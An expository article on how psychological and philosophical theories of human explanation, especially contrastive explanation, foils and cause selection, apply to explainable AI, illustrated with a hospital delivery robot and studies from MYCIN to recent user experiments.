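# Psychological and social-science theories of human explanation applied to machine explanation

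## What is an explanation of a machine, and why consult the study of human explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research aimed at making the decisions of computer systems understandable to people. Philosophers and psychologists have spent far longer studying how people explain events to one another. They have found that people tend to look for explanations when something surprises them, mention only a few of the causes, and adjust the account to the listener. Some XAI researchers hold that a machine should explain itself in a similar way. How far they are right depends on how good the theories of human explanation are, and on whether theories about explanation between two people also apply between a person and a machine.

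In a hypothetical hospital, a robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. Two corridors lead to one of the wards, and the robot usually takes the shorter one. One afternoon it takes the longer one. A nurse waiting for the delivery notices and wants to know what is going on.

### What counts as an explanation

If the robot were simple enough, the nurse might need no explanation. If its route planner were a list of five rules taped to its side, anyone could read them and work out the route. Such a system is understandable in itself. A large neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numbers that nobody can read as reasons, so another procedure has to produce an account after the decision. Researchers call this post-hoc explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the social science written for AI researchers, Miller (2018) treats both understandable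 systems and post-hoc explanation as ways for an observer to understand the cause of a decision.

An account produced afterwards can be wrong about the program it describes. It is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually produced the behaviour, and a fluent account can still be very unfaithful. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, warn that a language model answering on a robot's behalf without access to the robot's logs may make up the answer. A justification, by contrast, gives reasons for thinking a decision good and need not describe how the system reached it.

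The word "explanation" can also mean either a thing or an activity. The thing might be a sentence on the robot's screen, a chart, or a map with the route marked on it. In the activity, an explainer gives an account of an event to an explainee, and it succeeds when the explainee knows enough to understand why the event happened. Miller also includes the thinking beforehand, in which the explainer finds the causes of the event and chooses some of them to mention. On this view, a program that prints every cause of a decision has not yet explained it. The robot's log for the afternoon might hold thousands of accurate sensor readings and route costs, and a nurse reading it would still have to work out which of them explain the robot's decision.

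Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as this afternoon's detour. A global explanation covers how the system works in general, such as how the robot plans any route. Miller concentrates on local explanation because, he argues, people lose trust in a system when they cannot make sense of a particular thing it did. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) give global explanation more weight in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for a research programme of the American defence agency DARPA. They want users to be able to predict what the system will do, and an explanation of one decision does not give users the same information as an explanation of how the whole system works.

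### From rule traces to neural networks

Programs that explain themselves go back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. The best known is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, its explanations began when Edward Shortliffe added a debugging command that displayed the rule the program was working on in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that the same rule in English might be useful to a physician.

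Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe the mature version. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying a bacterium. It looked for rules that could conclude an identity, turned their conditions into new goals, and asked the doctor for facts it needed. It recorded these steps in a tree. When a doctor typed WHY, the program moved up the tree towards the larger goal, and when the doctor typed HOW, it moved down towards the evidence. In one consultation, the program asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and the program displayed the rule it was using. It had already established three properties of the organism, and if the infection came from outside the hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY displayed the next goal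 up, which was to identify the organism. When the doctor asked HOW the program had established one of the three properties, it replied that the doctor had supplied it.

These traces were about as faithful as an explanation can be, since the program displayed the rules it had used. *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) explains why most users still got little from them. A trace mirrored the layout of the knowledge base, which often made it hard to follow. It included arithmetic steps and repeated any deduction the program had made twice. Users who wanted a broad overview got minute detail, and the trace was not adapted to what they already knew or expected. Engineers hunting for a faulty rule did benefit, because they knew the other rules.

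A trace also could not justify the rules themselves. Swartout pointed out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that programmers need the knowledge that justifies the rules only while they write the program, and that this knowledge does not appear in the code. For example, under one MYCIN rule, an infected patient who lives in the San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. Mueller and colleagues observe that the program contained no record of how living there was related to the disease.

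Doctors did want explanations. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 demands on a computer adviser, on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its advice came first, with a mean of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth, at −0.45. The sample leaned towards doctors interested in computing, since 85 of the 146 had registered for a course on medical computing, but the subgroup differences found elsewhere in the survey did not appear in these ratings. MYCIN's explanations alone do not account for its failure to reach the wards. Mueller and colleagues also mention that a consultation took 20 minutes and that the wards had no computer terminals.

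Some designers were already drawing on human explanation. Gilbert describes BLAH, a 1980 program whose designer derived its rules for explaining from a study of people explaining things to each other. BLAH kept a separate record of what the user presumably already knew and left those steps out of its explanations. By the end of the decade, Gilbert was arguing that the system and user should negotiate an explanation through dialogue.

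Work on the subject then declined for roughly two decades from the early 1990s, a period that Mueller and colleagues call the "explainability winter". Neural networks revived the demand for explanations in the mid-2010s but made them harder to produce. MYCIN's rules had come from human experts, so turning them back into English was feasible, whereas a network holds no such rules. Many researchers built tools to show one another what their networks were doing, for instance by covering part of an image and watching how the classification changed. Miller charges that most of them relied on their own intuition about what would make a good explanation for anyone else.

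### The case for the social sciences

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued that the experts who understand a model best will often fail if they alone decide what counts as a good explanation of it. They borrowed a phrase from the software designer Alan Cooper, who used "inmates running the asylum" to describe programmers designing software for themselves.

To back this up, they checked a reading list of 23 articles that XAI researchers had compiled for a workshop that year. They excluded a survey of the psychology of explanation and five articles they judged off topic. Of the remaining 17, 11 cited no social-science research on explanation, four cited some, and one built on it. They could not trace the relevant reference in the last. Four of the 17 reported an evaluation with data from human behaviour. According to the article-by-article scores in the paper's appendix,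 none of the articles that cited social-science research was among these four.

Seventeen articles from one list cannot establish much about a field, and Miller and colleagues called their check a light scan. A much larger count gave a similar result. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7 per cent of the total, reported a human study. That figure is almost certainly too low, because the search missed any study whose title or abstract did not use one of a short list of phrases such as "user evaluation". Suh and colleagues cite a review by Nauta and others of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five included an evaluation with users. The true share may therefore be many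 times higher than 0.7 per cent, but most published methods would still lack any test on the people they are for.

To remedy this, Miller surveyed more than 250 social-science publications and drew out four findings. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect the explainer to pick out one or two of the many causes that contributed. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, even when the probabilities are correct. Finally, they explain as part of a conversation or other interaction, so the explanation depends on what the explainer thinks the other person believes.

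These findings arguably apply to machines because the person receiving the explanation is still human and brings to a robot expectations learned from other people. Miller argues only that the findings are a starting point, which seems right, since most of the evidence concerns people explaining things to people. Human explanations can also mislead, and Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation might suit a system meant to win trust. Mueller and colleagues, who read much of the same literature, add that psychology has no comprehensive theory of explanation that makes strong predictions. Designers can therefore take hypotheses from psychology, but they will have to test them with a machine as the explainer.

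Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller come from a second tradition, which studies how people explain and make decisions in their natural work settings. Miller asks what people accept as a good answer when they ask why something happened, while Hoffman, Klein and Mueller ask how someone comes to understand a complex system well enough to work with it. They therefore judge an explanation by how well person and machine perform together and by the user's mental model, the internal account of how the system works that lets the user explain and predict it. In their view, explaining takes time, as the user explores the system and each side adapts to the other. Their review, co-written with William Clancey, who had helped build MYCIN's explanation facility, predicts that the makers of neural-network explanations will have to relearn many of the lessons of expert systems. Miller later drew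 on this tradition in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), which bases a framework for decision support on Klein's theory of how experts make sense of a situation.

### What the nurse might ask

Which tradition is more useful at the ward desk depends partly on what the nurse wants to know, and there are many possibilities:

- Why did the robot take the long corridor rather than the short one?
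- Why did it take the long corridor today, when it took the short one yesterday?
- Why did this robot go the long way when the other delivery robot did not?
- Where is it now, and when will it arrive?
- How does it know what the short corridor is like at the moment?
- What would it do if something blocked the long corridor as well?
- Was the detour a good idea, with a patient waiting?
- How does it choose its routes in general?
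- Will it do the same tomorrow?

Only some of these are why-questions, which Miller's survey concentrates on, and some evidence suggests that users care more about the others. Wachowiak and colleagues showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work, and collected 1,893 questions that the participants would want such a robot to be able to answer. The largest of the 12 categories, with 21.4 per cent of the questions, was about details of what the robot had done or was doing. Participants rated questions about how the robot would handle difficult situations and how it made sure its actions were correct as most important. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating.

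That is awkward for a research field built around "why?" questions, though perhaps less so than it looks. The videos came from public robot demonstrations and averaged 35 seconds. Little in the material was likely to puzzle anyone, apart from a few written reports of mishaps, such as a broken plate. Gilbert had noted that people seem to want an explanation only when an expectation has failed, except in settings such as examinations and courtrooms. The nurse, for example, had expected the robot to come by the short corridor.

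## Why do people ask "why this rather than that"?

Philosophers call the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the person had in mind the "foil". For the nurse, the fact is the trip by the long corridor and the foil is the trip by the short one. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this fact rather than that foil?" Most of the researchers Miller surveys hold that every why-question has this form, even when the speaker mentions only the fact. If they are right, a machine often has to infer the foil before it can answer.

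### One fact, several questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Three things define the question: its topic (the fact to be explained), its contrast class (a set of alternatives that includes the topic), and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the person wants. If someone asks what circumstances led Adam to eat the apple rather than the pear, the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. That does not answer someone who asks what motives led Adam to eat the apple rather than refuse it.

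This account also covers questions that rest on a false assumption. A why-question presupposes that the topic is true and that everything else in the contrast class is false. If the nurse asks why the robot came the long way today rather than yesterday, but it came the long way on both days, the right response is to correct the question.

According to the essay *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, Alan Garfinkel independently reached a similar view at about the same time. The essay also recounts an apocryphal story Garfinkel used, in which a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly. Sutton's reply is true but doesn't help the priest, because it explains why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocers.

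### Lipton's difference condition

Lipton's *Making a Difference* compares three proposals for deciding which causes explain a fact relative to a given foil. It uses cases in which the fact and the foil could both have happened. In one case, the question is why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis.

On the exclusion model, an explainer first explains the fact and then points out that it ruled out the foil. This fails for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness did not protect Jones. David Lewis proposed that the explainer should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. His example was going to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains the choice, but the wish to be near good friends does not, because he had good friends in both places. Lewis's rule is too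 permissive, however. If Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would no longer explain the choice, but it would still pass his test, because it would not have been a cause of going to Oxford.

Lipton's own proposal is the difference condition. In the version Miller quotes, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no matching event in the case where Q failed to happen. Smith's syphilis therefore explains why Smith rather than Jones fell ill only if Jones never had syphilis, and the Monash invitation explains the trip only if no invitation came from Oxford.

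Suppose a bed stood in the robot's short route to the ward. If the route was clear yesterday, the bed explains why the robot took the long way today and not yesterday. But if the other delivery robot squeezed past the same bed ten minutes earlier, the bed does not explain why this robot went round and the other did not. That difference may be because this robot is wider.

Lipton admits that the condition is too simple. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which the temperature failed to rise. The condition also does not specify which absence matters. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that has no bearing on the choice between Monash and Oxford. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* gives the example of milk that goes off because Clover did not put it back in the fridge. The Queen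 did not put it back either, but nobody would accept that as the explanation. A program needs a rule to identify the relevant absence, which people usually see at once.

### Answering without all the causes

The difference condition is useful in practice because an explainer can satisfy it without knowing everything that contributed to the fact. Lipton imagines a car that belches thick black smoke. A complete account of the smoke would include many causes of the car's normal running, and a mechanic who removed one of those might only stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally leads more directly to the fault. Miller makes a similar point with a program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders. Having six legs is enough to explain why the program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", even though it is not enough to make something a beetle.

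According to Lipton, foils help in two ways. First, they narrow down the ways in which the fact could have failed to happen. Lewis might have failed to go to Monash in countless ways, and going to Oxford is only one of them. Second, they hold fixed whatever the two cases have in common, including things the person asking does not know about. Suppose India had no food reserves this year or last year, and a drought only this year. The drought then explains why there was a famine this year rather than last year, and the lack of reserves does not. If the foil is instead another country that had the same drought but no famine, the drought cannot explain the difference, but India's lack of reserves may.

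Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers whom Miller discusses, think that not all why-questions have a foil, because people sometimes ask a plain "why?" out of curiosity and want an unbroken chain of causes leading to the fact. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) argues against the stronger claim that the truth of an explanation depends on a contrast that the context supplies. For designers, this dispute probably matters less than how often users have a foil in mind. Someone whose expectation has just failed usually has one, namely what they expected.

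### The definition in symbols

A program can apply the difference condition only if someone states it precisely enough to check. Miller gave such a statement in 2021, building on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of causation, and *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) restates it.

A causal model M consists of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the others. A context u sets the background conditions. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context. X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold: X = x and φ are both true, φ would have been false if X had taken some other value (perhaps with certain other variables held at their actual values), and X = x contains nothing superfluous. Any part of an actual cause is a partial cause.

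Let φ be the fact and ψ the foil. The pair ⟨X = x, X = x′⟩ is a contrastive cause of ⟨φ, ψ⟩ in (M, u) under these conditions:

- **X = x is a partial cause of φ in (M, u).** It helped to bring about the fact.
- **(M, u) ⊨ ¬ψ.** The foil did not happen.
- **For some variables W and values w, X = x′ is a partial cause of ψ in (M[W←w], u).** M[W←w] is the model after an intervention that sets W to w. In some altered version of the situation, the other value of X would have helped to bring about the foil.
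- **xᵢ ≠ xᵢ′ for every variable Xᵢ in X.** The pair contains only differences, as Lipton's condition requires.
- **The pair is maximal.** No larger pair that contains it meets the other conditions, so it omits no relevant difference.

In the robot's case, let D be 1 if the ward has ordered medicine and B be 1 if a bed blocks the short route. The robot stays in the pharmacy if D = 0. If D = 1, it takes the long route when B = 1 and the short route when B = 0. The order and the bed both caused the long trip, since the robot would not have made it if either had been missing. But only the bed explains why the robot took the long route rather than the short one. ⟨B = 1, B = 0⟩ is a contrastive cause because changing B to 0 produces the short trip, while changing D to 0 produces no trip.

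A contrastive explanation also depends on what the explainee knows. The definition represents this knowledge as a set K of contexts that the explainee considers possible. The fact must be true and the foil false in every context in K, which means that the explainee is certain of both. In every context in K where X = x holds, the pair of X = x and X = x′ must be a contrastive cause in a weaker sense that allows superfluous parts. The pair must also be as small as this condition allows. Finally, X = x must be true in some contexts in K and false in others, and the same must hold for X = x′ after some intervention.

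That last requirement ensures that the answer tells the listener something new, but it has a slightly odd consequence in the toy model. A nurse who knows the robot's rule and sees the robot arrive by the long route can already work out that a bed is in the way, so by this definition the bed does not count as an explanation for that nurse.

McAreavey and Liu found that Miller's definition can allow even odder explanations. In one example, a forest fire can start from lightning alone, or from a dropped match if there is also spilt benzine. The explainee knows that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match, there was benzine. Miller's definition then allows the explanation that there was a fire, rather than no fire, because nobody dropped a match. McAreavey and Liu attribute this to the definition of ordinary, non-contrastive explanation on which Miller's definition is built. They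 prove that, when fact and foil cannot both be true, Miller's definition amounts to pairing a partial explanation of the fact with a partial explanation of the foil, with every variable taking a different value in the two. A better definition of ordinary explanation can therefore replace the old one, and neither of the two they try allows the absurd explanation.

### Foils and counterfactuals

People easily confuse contrastive explanation with counterfactual explanation because both refer to something that did not happen. The foil in a contrastive explanation is an outcome that did not happen, while a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the causes or inputs. According to *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024), a contrastive explanation explains why the fact occurred and the foil did not, and a counterfactual explanation identifies which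 past events would have caused the foil.

A statement about what would have changed the robot's route can be true without explaining why it took the route it did. Suppose the robot calls a porter to clear its path for urgent deliveries. Then it would have come the short way if the nurse had marked the delivery as urgent. Knowing this may help the nurse next time, but it doesn't tell the nurse about the bed.

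McAreavey and Liu set out the standard form of counterfactual explanations in machine learning. A trained classifier f predicts y for an input x. The explanation is another input, x′, for which f makes a different prediction, y′. Many inputs qualify, so the program picks one by a rule of thumb, such as closeness to x. Surveys have found more than 350 papers on the method, but McAreavey and Liu point out that the rules of thumb often have little theoretical or empirical support.

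Advocates of counterfactual explanations have argued that they suit people because everyday reasoning is contrastive. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested how much these explanations help, with 236 people recruited online and a model that predicted Dutch house prices. They assigned each person to one of four groups. One group got no explanation, and another got scores for the importance of each feature of the house. A third got point counterfactuals, each giving a single set of changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000. The fourth got interval counterfactuals, which gave ranges of values instead.

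For each of the first 20 houses, participants saw the details, the model's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price. The interval group's estimates were significantly closer to the true price than those of the group without explanations, but the point group's were not (p = 0.079). In the last 30 trials, participants could either estimate the price themselves or leave it to the model. The interval group left it to the model more often than the group without explanations, but only when the researchers hid none of the house's details.

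Röber and colleagues count the more accurate estimates as a gain in understanding, and conclude that intervals are better than the other explanations. Both claims seem too strong. Estimating a price with the model's prediction on the screen is only an indirect test of whether someone understands the model. In the middle 20 trials, participants had to predict the model's output from the details of the house, which is a more direct test, and the groups did not differ significantly. The difference between intervals and point counterfactuals was not significant either. The researchers also chose the foil, so participants may never have wondered why a house was not €50,000 cheaper.

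### Six factors or two

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows more directly how a foil changes an answer. A BDI agent is a program that acts on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and its options form a tree of goals and plans. In Winikoff's example, the agent wants coffee. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. The coffee in Ann's office is free and decent, but available only when Ann is in. Shop coffee is good but expensive. This time, the agent has money, both cards are available and Ann is out. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee.

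The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" contains six factors, but the answer to "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" contains only two of them.

| Factor in the full answer | Against the foil "a colleague's card" | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | Drops out | Either card serves this goal |
| A staff card was available | Drops out | Both options share this condition |
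| Ann was not in the office | Drops out | It bears on kitchen or office, not on which card |
| The agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Drops out | It bears on kitchen or shop, not on which card |
| The agent had its own card | Stays | Only the option it took depends on this |
| The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's | Stays | It decided between fact and foil |

The program finds the lowest point in the tree where the path to the fact and the path to the foil separate. It keeps the reasons for the choice at that point and for the steps below it on the way to the fact, and discards everything above. It also discards the preconditions of earlier actions because, Winikoff argues, someone who asks about one action presumably found nothing surprising in the actions before it.

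The explanation can leave out more factors when the foil is closer to what the agent did. If someone asked why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, the paths would separate at the top of the tree, so all six factors would stay under the same rules.

To measure more generally how much shorter contrastive answers are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and compared the full answer for each action with the contrastive answer for each valid foil. Once the full answer had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly constant however long the full answer became. This is good evidence that foils keep answers short, as long as the foil is available to the program.

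It is less clear whether people are better off with the short answers. Winikoff recruited participants online and analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after dropping people who failed attention checks or answered two sets of questions about trust inconsistently. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones, and a third got none.

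On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant, though the drone result was borderline (p = 0.042). Contrastive explanations also made people more confident that the system had acted correctly in two of the six scenarios, and gave them a greater sense of understanding it in one. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ.

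Neither contrastive nor full explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who got full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. If so, contrastive explanations may do better than full ones partly because they do less harm. Trust and confidence are also imperfect measures here, since an explanation that exposes a doubtful decision should lower both.

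### When the system guesses the wrong foil

At the end of the survey, every participant saw both explanations for each scenario and chose between them. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. Winikoff gives a plausible reason why participants preferred the full explanation in one scenario. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the program took tossing the pancake as the foil. The pancake was ready to flip in either case, so the program left that fact out. Participants who were wondering why the robot had flipped the pancake at that moment, rather than why it had used a spatula, needed that fact.

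This is Sutton's mistake in a machine explanation. A contrastive explanation with the wrong foil can leave out the important cause, which a full explanation would include, though perhaps buried among five others. What remains is still true, so the user may not realise that anything is missing.

Ordinary questions seldom make the foil explicit. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed. It fails if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. People are good at picking up the intended foil from wording and tone. Miller suggests that machines infer it from what would have been normal in the situation, or from the user's gaze and gestures. Another clue, from Lipton's work, is that a sensible foil has a history much like that of the fact.

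When the user does not state a foil, Winikoff's program removes a factor only if it would do so for every valid foil. This keeps the needed factor, provided that the user's foil is among those the program recognises, but the answer may be no shorter. In the coffee example, going to the shop is a valid foil, so the answer to a bare "why?" would again include all six factors.

The simplest remedy, which Winikoff recommends, is to let the user name the foil. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that users would welcome this. It tested explanations for a system that steers ships clear of one another. The system scores possible manoeuvres on seven costs, including collision risk and departure from the planned course, and proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain manoeuvre a against manoeuvre b, the program finds every cost f for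 which f(a) < f(b), selects the one with the largest gap, and displays it in terms a navigator would recognise, such as how close the ships will pass. Each proposal came with two foils, the original route and the best manoeuvre of a type that the researchers had picked by hand, such as a turn to port.

Four experienced deck officers each watched four simulated encounters and decided whether to accept the proposal. They generally rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system's reasoning. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and their ratings suggested a heavier workload. The ratings cannot establish much because the study had only four participants and no comparison group. Jose and colleagues call the study exploratory and warn that novelty may have made the results more favorable.

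One officer thought foils with reduced speed were unnecessary, since ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the foil themselves, and one suggested that the system could offer a first option for the supervisor to change. In an encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of the four rejected the proposal. They wanted to contact the other ships and make a different manoeuvre, even though it broke one of the rules for preventing collisions.

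Even with the right foil, the explanation in that case is incomplete. The program reports only the costs that are lower under its own proposal. An officer who is thinking of overruling it also needs to know where the alternative would do better, and a contrastive explanation of this kind leaves that out by design.

Several differences may also remain even with the right foil, and Lipton's condition does not determine which to mention. Winikoff's program lists them all, while the ship system shows only the one with the largest gap in cost. Neither study tested whether people would have picked the same differences.

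## How do people pick a few causes out of many?

A clear foil can still leave several causes to choose from. Suppose the robot took the long corridor because a bed blocked the short one and because a rule forbids it to wait for obstacles to move. If either the bed or the rule had been absent, the robot would have taken the short corridor, though without the rule it would first have waited for the bed to move. Both facts help explain why it took the long corridor rather than the short one, but a porter answering the nurse would almost certainly mention only the bed.

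Psychologists call the choice of a few causes out of many "explanation selection". Lombrozo (2012), in *Explanation and Abductive Inference*, distinguishes a selected explanation from a complete one. If Carl orders carrot cake rather than chocolate cake, the selected explanation is that carrot cake is his favourite. A complete explanation would add that people tend to order what they like, and could in principle go back to the origin of the universe. Even simple events have more causes than anyone would list. The psychologist Denis Hilton diagrammed the causes of a fatal car accident described in a few paragraphs, and the diagram contained over 20 events and 30 causes.

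### What makes a cause stand out

Abnormality is probably the criterion with the most experimental support. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, but the explosion also required oxygen in the atmosphere. According to Hilton and Slugoski's abnormal conditions model, people mention only the seals because oxygen is present at every launch, whereas most shuttles have sound seals.

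An event can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a rule. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes experiments about a receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, though both usually do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem, but less so when the rules let professors take pens. In another version, professors always took pens and assistants never did, although only assistants were allowed to. Participants still tended to pick the professor, so the broken rule mattered more to them than the assistant's unusual behaviour.

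A robot therefore cannot find the abnormal cause just by counting events in its log. If staff leave beds in the short corridor every day against hospital policy, a robot that only counts events would class the bed as normal, but the nurse would probably still want to hear about it.

People also favour causes they can easily imagine having gone differently, which psychologists call mutable. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story in which a teenager on drugs drives a truck into Mr Jones's car and kills him. In one version Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left a little early. Participants completed a sentence beginning "if only" as a member of his family might. They tended to undo the unusual route in the first version and the early departure in the second. They did not simply undo the least probable event in the story. Participants who were asked to imagine being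 the teenager's family instead more often undid something the teenager had done.

Deliberate actions are especially easy to imagine happening differently. In a story by Girotto and colleagues, a Mr Bianchi gets home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she dies. Three events outside his control delayed him, but he also chose to stop at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly imagined him skipping the bar, wherever that stop came in the sequence. Hilton and colleagues found a similar preference when ice on a road caused an accident. People thought the best explanation was that someone had sprayed the road on purpose, followed by someone spilling water by accident, and then a storm. Similarly, if someone had put the bed in the corridor deliberately, saying so would probably make a better answer than mentioning the bed alone, but a route planner seldom has that information.

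Philosophers have added necessity and sufficiency to the list. Lipton imagines beetles whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. The temperature explains the long wings better than the mutation a particular beetle has, because the other mutation would also have produced them. James Woodward argues that people also prefer causes that are sufficient with little else in place, and that would still have produced the effect if other conditions had been somewhat different.

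### Degrees of responsibility

Necessity can come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure it by counting how much else would have to change before the outcome depended on a given cause. If k is the smallest number of such changes, the cause's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1).

Anything that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five of the other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and one more switch would have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter's responsibility for the victory is 1/6. If the actual result is 6–5, any one of the six could have reversed it alone, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1.

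Degree of responsibility leaves out what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, degree of blame, as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to have, given what the agent knows before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one of them has live bullets, and none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Neither measure settles moral questions, because both leave out the agent's intentions and what else the agent could have done.

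Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested the responsibility measure with a team game. Each player counted the triangles in a picture, and the team won or lost depending on how accurate the counts were. Participants then rated how responsible each player was. The measure predicted their ratings better than a simple test of whether each player had made the difference or a score for how far off each count was.

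But it cannot explain why the porter mentions the bed rather than the rule. Removing either would have prevented the detour, so both have a responsibility of 1.

### The sampling model

Icard and colleagues offer an explanation that does separate the two. On their model, someone judging whether C caused E imagines a series of alternative situations. The more normal C is, the more often these situations include it. What the person checks depends on whether C is present:

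- If C is absent, the person keeps the other facts as they were and checks whether E would have failed to happen. This tests whether C was necessary.
- If C is present, the person lets the other facts vary and checks whether E would still have happened. This tests whether C was sufficient.

The causal strength of C is the share of these checks that it passes:

strength of C = P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

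P(C) stands for how normal C is, which depends on both how common it is and whether it follows the rules. If E needs both C and another cause A, the necessity of C is 1. Its sufficiency is P(A), because C produces E only when A is there too. The formula then becomes

strength of C = 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A).

Suppose a bed blocks the short corridor on one trip in ten, and the rule against waiting applies on nine trips in ten. The bed's strength is then 1 − 0.1 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99, and the rule's is 1 − 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19. For the bed, people mostly imagine trips without it, and the robot takes no detour on those. For the rule, they mostly imagine trips where it applies, but the robot rarely takes a detour on those because the corridor is usually clear. The model therefore predicts that people will name the bed.

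The result reverses if either cause would have been enough. C is then not necessary, because A would have produced E anyway, but it is fully sufficient, so its strength is P(C). If cleaners close the short corridor on nine afternoons in ten, and today a bed was also standing in it, the closure is the stronger cause in the model.

| Two causes of the detour | Responsibility of each | Strength of the unusual cause | Strength of the usual cause |
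|---|---|---|---|
| The detour needs both (bed and rule) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Either is enough (bed or closure) | 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Icard and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had considered this reversal, so they ran two experiments to test for it. In one of the stories, Billy and Suzy walk into an office and set off a motion detector, although Billy should have stayed away. Depending on the version, the detector responds to a single person or only to two people at once. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy had caused the outcome. When the outcome needed both people, the average rating across the stories was 5.61 if Billy had broken a rule and 3.37 if he had not. When one person was enough, it was 3.25 if he had broken a rule and 4.18 if he had not. The second experiment replaced broken rules with unlikely events and produced the same pattern.

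This is a problem for the theory that people name rule-breakers as causes because they want to blame them, since Billy behaved just as badly when the detector needed only one person. It is less clear that people sample situations in their heads. Icard and colleagues did not test this directly, and their experiments covered only systems with two causes. At least one later model fits a more detailed set of people's ratings better than theirs does.

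In *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, an earlier version of the theory, Icard and Knobe (2016) use an analogy to explain why rules would affect which situations people imagine. When people watch someone struggle with a difficult puzzle, they tend to think of good moves the person could have made, even if the person was unlikely to make them.

For a designer, the reversal matters more than the exact formula. A program that always reported the most unusual cause would mention the bed even on an afternoon when the cleaners had closed the corridor anyway. The program has to account for how the causes combine as well as how common each one is.

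### One cause or several

Some research suggests that people prefer explanations with few causes. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* describes an early experiment about Cheryl, who has nausea, weight gain and fatigue. Participants strongly preferred to explain all three symptoms by pregnancy rather than by a combination of a stomach virus, a lack of exercise and mononucleosis. This preference may simply be good reasoning, because three independent causes are unlikely to occur at once.

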